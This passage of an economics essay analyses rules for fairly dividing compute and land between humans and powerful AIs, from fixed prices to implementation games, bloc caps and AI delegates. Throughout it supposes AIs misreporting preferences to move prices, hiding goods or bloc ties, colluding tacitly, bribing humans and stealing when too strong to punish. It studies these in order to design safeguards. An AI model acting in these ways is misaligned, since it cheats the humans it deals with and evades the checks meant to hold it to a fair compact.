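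To keep reports honest under partial allocation, the organiser discards 39% of the compute and the land. The human ends up with much less than the 0.548 it gets from a manipulated market, and both sides would prefer equal division. Partial allocation does better than equal division only if tastes differ more sharply. In a symmetric two-good market, each side would have to want to spend at least about 89% of its income on its favourite good.

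Cole and colleagues' rule guarantees every participant at least 1/e, or about 37%, of its honest market utility, for a very large class of preferences. (The two-good example also ends at 0.368, but this is a coincidence, since the guarantee there would be 37% of 0.606.) They also prove that no strategyproof rule can guarantee more than 50% in general, even with linear preferences. For two goods, *Truthfulness, Proportional Fairness, and Efficiency* (2012) gives a rule with a better guarantee, under which all n bidders get the same fraction of their honest market utility, and that fraction is at least n/(n + 1). With two bidders, the guarantee in the example is two thirds of 0.606, or 0.404, which is still less than an equal share would be worth.

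Adding participants makes the waste worse. With Cobb-Douglas preferences, the fraction of its bundle that each participant keeps falls towards 37% as the market grows. An AI facing 99 humans would lose about 63% of its bundle just to remove a temptation worth 0.01% of its utility.

Somebody also has to keep the discarded goods out of use. Once the market closes, both sides would like to renegotiate who gets that 39%, and a powerful AI might take it. The organiser could give the goods to a third party, but only one whose welfare neither side cares about. Otherwise the AI would value the gift and again have a reason to lie.

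### Prices fixed in advance

The organiser can also announce a price before reading any reports, so that neither side can change it. Each side starts with an equal share and states how much it wants to trade at that price. They then trade the smaller of the two amounts. A side that understates how much it wants to trade may trade less than it wants, and a side that overstates it may have to trade more, so both do best by being honest.

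Barberà and Jackson (1995) show in *Strategy-Proof Exchange* that essentially the only strategyproof rules for exchange are those in which participants trade in a limited number of proportions set in advance. The number of proportions a rule can offer grows with the number of participants, but the outcome remains inefficient even in very large economies.

In the two-good example, everything depends on the price that the organiser picks.

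| Price of land in compute | Land traded | AI's utility | Human's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.250 | 0.548 | 0.638 |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.606 | 0.606 |
| 1.5 | 0.167 | 0.638 | 0.548 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.626 | 0.522 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

At a price of 1, both sides get the full honest outcome. At a price of 1.5, the result is exactly the AI's monopoly outcome, even though both sides have told the truth. At a price of 4, the human no longer wants to buy land, so trade stops.

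An AI that can influence the price-setter can shift prices without lying about its tastes in the market. It could argue that land is scarcer than it looks, supply the forecasts that the price-setter relies on, or behave differently in earlier markets if the organiser takes the price from past data. A compact between humanity and one AI has no outside market of small traders from which to copy a price. An organiser who already knew both sides' tastes could calculate the right price, but would not need their reports.

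The best reply to this objection is that the price doesn't have to be exactly right. Suppose the organiser knows only that the right price is around 1, and picks 0.67, 1 or 1.5 at random with equal probability. Each side then gets 0.597 on average, less than 2% below the honest outcome. The AI could still gain by shifting the range, but people can set the range publicly, years before the division, so that others have time to check it.

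Fixed prices can also protect a human who misjudges their needs. At a price of 1, a human who mistakenly wants to keep only 0.05 of the compute offers to trade away 0.45. The AI wants only 0.3, so they trade only that much, and the human gets 0.606 by luck.

If there are many participants, one side usually wants to trade more than the other, and the organiser has to ration it. Filling orders in proportion to their size would encourage everyone to exaggerate. *Divide-and-Permute* (Thomson, 2004) mentions a known solution for dividing a single good, the uniform rule, which gives participants no reason to lie. When there isn't enough to go round, everyone gets what they ask for up to a common limit. But an AI that trades under nine names would have nine times the limit.

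### Prices that leave out one's own report

The organiser could quote each participant a separate price that depends only on what the others report. The AI's own report would then not affect the prices it pays. In *Simple strategy-proof approximately Walrasian mechanisms*, Kovalenkov (2002) presents mechanisms under which telling the truth is always best, however small the economy, and whose results usually approach those of the competitive market as the economy grows.

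The participants may together ask for more than exists. *The Generalized Random Priority Mechanism with Budgets* lists Kovalenkov's mechanism among several attractive ones with this defect.

This defect makes the rule unworkable in the two-good example. The AI's prices would come from the human's report alone, and because the human cares mostly about land, land would cost the AI four times as much as compute. The AI would spend its equal share on 2 units of compute and 0.125 units of land. The human would face the opposite prices and ask for 2 units of land and 0.125 units of compute. Total demand for each good would be more than twice the stock. With ten humans and ten AIs acting independently, however, demand would exceed the stock by only 2%, and the organiser could cover the difference from a small reserve.

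The mechanism in *The Generalized Random Priority Mechanism with Budgets* stays feasible by capping what each participant can take, and the cap doesn't depend on that participant's report. A crude way to set such a cap is to let participants choose in random order from whatever is left. This works badly with two parties. If the AI went first at the prices above, it would take all the compute and 0.375 of the land, leaving the human with no compute and a utility of zero. Each side would get a utility of 0.82 if it went first and zero if it went second, for an average of 0.41.

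In *Robust Mechanism Design of Exchange*, Andreyanov and Sadzik (2016) state the trade-off more generally. They construct a mechanism for markets with many participants that rewards honesty, leaves nobody worse off for taking part and never runs a deficit. Its inefficiency is proportional to one participant's effect on the market price, and they prove that no mechanism meeting their conditions can do better. The efficiency lost in securing honesty is therefore small where each participant has little effect on the price, and largest in a compact between two parties.

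Leaving out an AI's own report also does little good if the prices still depend on the reports of its copies. The organiser has to leave out the entire bloc's reports, which requires knowing who belongs to it. An AI that can hide its connections could defeat this rule without lying about its preferences. The organiser could respond by treating all systems built on the same model, or run by the same company, as one bloc unless they show otherwise. This would wrongly group some independent AIs, but it would do them little harm, since they would lose only the ability to influence one another's prices.

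### Games that lead back to a fair division

The organiser can also accept that participants will act strategically, and design the rules so that strategic play ends in a fair division. Economists call this implementation. The organiser tries to choose a game whose Nash equilibria are exactly the outcomes the organiser considers fair.

Thomson's divide-and-permute is a simple game of this kind. With two parties, it works as follows:

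1. The human and the AI each propose a way to split the goods into two bundles, one for each of them.
2. Each also chooses whether to swap the two bundles.
3. If their proposed divisions differ, both get nothing.
4. If the divisions match, the organiser carries out the swaps and hands over the bundles.

Once the two sides agree on a division, either side can get either bundle by changing its decision about swapping. An outcome is therefore stable only if each side likes its own bundle at least as much as the other's. Thomson proves that, for any number of participants, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly the envy-free divisions.

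Requiring an envy-free division protects the human less than the market does, because such a division can be worth less to the human than an equal share. The envy-free division that is best for the AI gives it about 0.957 of the compute and 0.315 of the land, which it values at 0.766. The human values its own bundle at only 0.394, but it values the AI's bundle at 0.394 too, so it has no envy and would gain nothing by swapping. If one side divides and the other chooses, the result is the same when the AI divides and knows the human's tastes, because, as Thomson notes, the divider gets its favourite envy-free division. If the human divides, it can guarantee itself 0.5 by splitting everything equally.

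The penalty for disagreement makes this worse, because an AI that announces its favourite division and refuses to change it leaves the human to choose between 0.394 and nothing. With three or more participants, Thomson can avoid destroying anything by giving the whole stock to the others when the two proposers disagree, but a two-party compact has no others to receive it. The organiser could instead hand out equal shares after a disagreement, which would remove the threat but could make disagreement itself a stable outcome.

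Thomson also builds games for stricter standards of fairness, both alone and combined with efficiency. Under the strictest, each participant must like its own bundle at least as much as any mixture of everybody's bundles. If preferences are smooth, an efficient division that meets this standard is an equal-income market outcome. Efficiency implies prices at which all participants value small trades the same way. If a small step towards another participant's bundle never benefits a participant, the other bundle can't cost more than its own at those prices. The same holds in the other direction, so all bundles cost the same. In the two-good example, the only such division gives each side 0.606.

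Some of these games need an awkward device in which participants announce whole numbers that determine who gets to choose from a certain set of options. Thomson acknowledges that other economists have criticised such devices, but replies that few standards of fairness would be achievable without them. Egalitarian equivalence is an attractive idea of equality that requires everybody to be indifferent between their own bundle and one common reference bundle. Hayashi (2023) shows in *Egalitarian equivalence and implementability imply equal division* that any implementable rule satisfying it must be equal division.

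*Let them cheat!* (Velez and Thomson, 2012) keeps the participants' reports but changes how the organiser uses them. It measures a participant's sacrifice by the size of the set of available bundles that the participant would prefer to its own. The organiser picks a division at which everyone's sacrifice is equal and as small as possible. Participants can manipulate this rule, but when they all do so and their reports settle into an equilibrium, the result is an equal-income market outcome, with purchases limited to the available stock. Every such market outcome is also an equilibrium. In the two-good example, both sides would lie and both would end up with 0.606, compared with 0.580 when they lied about spending shares in the ordinary market.

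The theorem requires all goods to be normal, meaning that a participant with more income wants more of each. Compute and land are normal in the example. Without this condition, the equilibria can fail to be market outcomes, and Velez and Thomson (2009), in an earlier version of the paper, warn that they may not even be efficient.

The result also requires both sides to know enough to reach an equilibrium. An honest human facing a strategic AI would do worse under equal sacrifice than in the ordinary market. Suppose the AI claims that a unit of compute and a unit of land are worth the same to it, and the organiser measures sacrifices by area. The AI then gets about 0.666 and the human about 0.541. So a rule with better equilibria can be worse for people who can't find them. A defender of the rule could answer that the human needs only good advice about how to report, which another AI might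 supply, though the human would then have to trust that AI.

### Capping what a bloc can spend

The remaining remedies leave the market alone and change who takes part in it. A bloc's power depends on its share of all income, so the organiser could cap that share. Here is one AI facing truthful humans with the tastes of the two-good example:

| AI's share of all income | AI's utility with its best report | Humans' loss from the AI's misreporting |
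|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.638 | 9.6% |
| 33% | 0.483 | 3.7% |
| 10% | 0.191 | 0.2% |

The cap works, but mostly by making the AI poorer. Reducing the AI's share from a half to a third lowers its utility by 0.155, while the manipulation that worried the organiser lowered the human's by 0.058. An AI with a real claim to half the resources could reasonably object that the cap is just a cut in its share. A cap is easier to defend when a bloc has grown by copying itself, because it then takes away only what the copying added, though the copies may have claims of their own.

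A capable AI could also evade the cap by promising to reward humans after the market closes if they submit reports that suit it. The organiser issues the tokens and can see who spends them, but it can't see private promises. The organiser could ban people from transferring goods for some years after the division, which would make such promises risky to rely on but would also block useful trades.

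### Requiring AIs to compete

Competition reduces market power without taking income from AIs as a group. In the earlier example with two truthful humans, competition between two AIs cut the humans' loss from 9.6% to 3.6%. But the pricing experiments suggest that AIs can learn to avoid competing without any agreement that an inspector could find.

*Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (2021) proposes severely punishing anti-competitive agreements among superintelligent AIs and rewarding any member that informs on the others. In the example with two AIs, the agreement is worth 2.1% of each AI's utility, so if the market runs only once, a reward slightly larger than this would tempt either AI to inform. The reward wouldn't tempt copies that share a single goal, and two AIs that cooperate without an agreement have nothing to report.

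Competition could also help by giving humans someone else to trade with. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) models an AI that cares nothing for human welfare but wants something humans produce. (Thompson is not the Thomson of the fair-division papers.) In the simplest version, humans can punish theft, and the AI trades honestly as long as humans would lose less from punishing theft than from the theft itself.

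Thompson then makes the AI too strong to punish. If a rival AI exists, humans can move part of their production to its territory. The local AI can steal everything once, for a payoff of S, and earn only s in later periods because the humans have left. Or it can take a moderate amount, T, every period. If d is the weight it gives to the next period relative to this one, it limits itself to the moderate amount when

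d(S − s) ≥ S − T

For example, if S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, the AI restrains itself if it values the next period at least half as much as the present one. A monopolist faces the same condition, but its income would fall after a theft because people with nothing left to gain stop producing. A patient AI therefore restrains itself with or without rivals. In this model, competition instead protects humans against an impatient AI, since those who can flee lose less in later periods than those who are trapped.

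The model is about theft, not equal-income markets, but it bears on every rule in this section. In both of these versions, an AI that is too strong to punish never trades honestly. It does trade in Thompson's last version, where it has only one chance to take anything. Humans there produce only enough to live on, which leaves little to steal, so a patient AI pays them in advance to produce more. But an equal-income market divides land and chips that already exist, and humans can't protect those by refusing to produce them. An AI too strong to punish would have little reason to accept half of them, let alone a rule about reports. However, anyone proposing an equal-income compact already assumes that the AI has some reason to honour it, perhaps because humans could make a conflict damaging or because other AIs would step in. The same reason can support a somewhat stricter rule, provided the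 AI still does better under it than by walking away. This favours remedies that sacrifice little, since an AI should be more willing to accept an average of 0.597 at prices drawn by lot than 0.368 and the destruction of two fifths of the goods.

### One rule at a time may achieve nothing

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, study market power in today's more familiar sense, in which a foreign monopolist sells AI services to a country's firms. The monopolist charges each firm a fixed access fee and a fee per unit of use. Firms adopt the technology only if it beats their old methods, so a higher access fee lowers the usage fee they will accept. The monopolist typically raises its fees until firms are just willing to adopt. If a regulator caps one fee, the monopolist raises the other. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that regulating only one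 fee doesn't guarantee any improvement, but that regulating both, along with policies that find productive work for displaced workers, can raise national welfare.

Their AI is a product with a seller, and budgets are not equal, but the same substitution happens in the two-good example. An AI that brings its own share to market can get the same bundle by misreporting its tastes or by hiding 0.208 of the land. An organiser who could read the AI's preferences perfectly would gain nothing unless inspectors could also find the hidden land. A rule that fixes the price works against both methods because the AI can no longer influence the price.

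Athey and Scott Morton also suggest that open models and fast followers can limit a dominant supplier's market power. They warn that a country that lets its own industries decline may lose its alternatives, and therefore its ability to bargain. Humans who relied on one AI for everything would be in a similar position when they needed to enforce a compact.

### Letting humans bargain as one

If the AIs act as a bloc, humans could form one too. When nine truthful humans face nine coordinated AIs, the humans lose 9.6% to the AIs' misreporting. If the humans agree on a joint report, the outcome is the same as when a single human and a single AI both misreport. Each side gets 0.580, compared with 0.606 when both are honest, so the humans' loss falls to 4.3%. The AIs fall from 0.638 to 0.580, and more is wasted overall than when only the AIs misreported.

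The agreement would be hard to maintain. A member who reports honestly gains about 3.6%, because the others still make the sacrifices that hold prices down. The AIs could encourage members to defect by truthfully telling each human that they would gain by reporting honestly. People could avoid this problem by having an elected body submit one report for everybody, which would also leave the AIs fewer individuals to bribe or persuade.

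A body that reports tastes on behalf of many humans would have to decide whose tastes to report. Humans who want land and humans who want compute gain from opposite price changes, so a majority could use the joint report against a minority. A human who reports truthfully for themselves is guaranteed at least what an equal share would be worth to them. They lose that guarantee when representatives report for them, unless the body promises the same minimum to each member.

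### Giving humans AI delegates

An AI delegate could make up for the human's lack of information and skill by studying the other AI's past purchases, estimating its tastes and working out the best reply. In the two-good example, this would raise the human's utility from 0.548 to 0.580 if both sides report spending shares and reach the equilibrium.

A delegate would help the human more by getting their preferences right than by giving strategic advice. In the earlier example, underestimating the need for compute lost the human 0.112, over three times what the strategic advice gains. Getting preferences right is also safer, since the delegate only has to understand its user and doesn't have to outwit anyone.

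The delegate might serve the other side. If it is a copy of the other AI, or comes from the same developer, the two might collude in ways the human can't detect. Even a loyal delegate could fail if the other AI is much more capable and feeds it misleading evidence. Several delegates from different developers would help, because the human could compare their advice before submitting a report.

The organiser could also show each side its bundle before the division becomes final and, in a two-party compact, let either side insist on equal shares instead. To use that right well, the human would only have to compare the offered bundle with an equal share, without knowing the AI's tastes, following its reasoning or proving that it lied. A delegate that had learned what its user needs could help with the comparison.
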